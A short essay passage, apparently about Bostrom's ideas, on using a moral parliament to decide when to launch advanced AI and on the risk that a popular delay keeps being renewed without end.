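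The result of a moral parliament depends on how the person using it divides the seats, and she has consulted nobody else. It can help her decide what to support, or help an official decide how to vote, but a developer can't use it to claim that the public has agreed.

A delay that suits most delegates could also continue forever. Bostrom compares this to someone who has decided to swim but hesitates at the edge of the cold water. When the launch date arrives, people may say "not today", and say so again at every later date. This could happen even if no individual changed their mind, because each generation in charge might be young and healthy enough to prefer waiting a few decades. The person-affecting delegates could guard against this by insisting on an expiry date for each delay.
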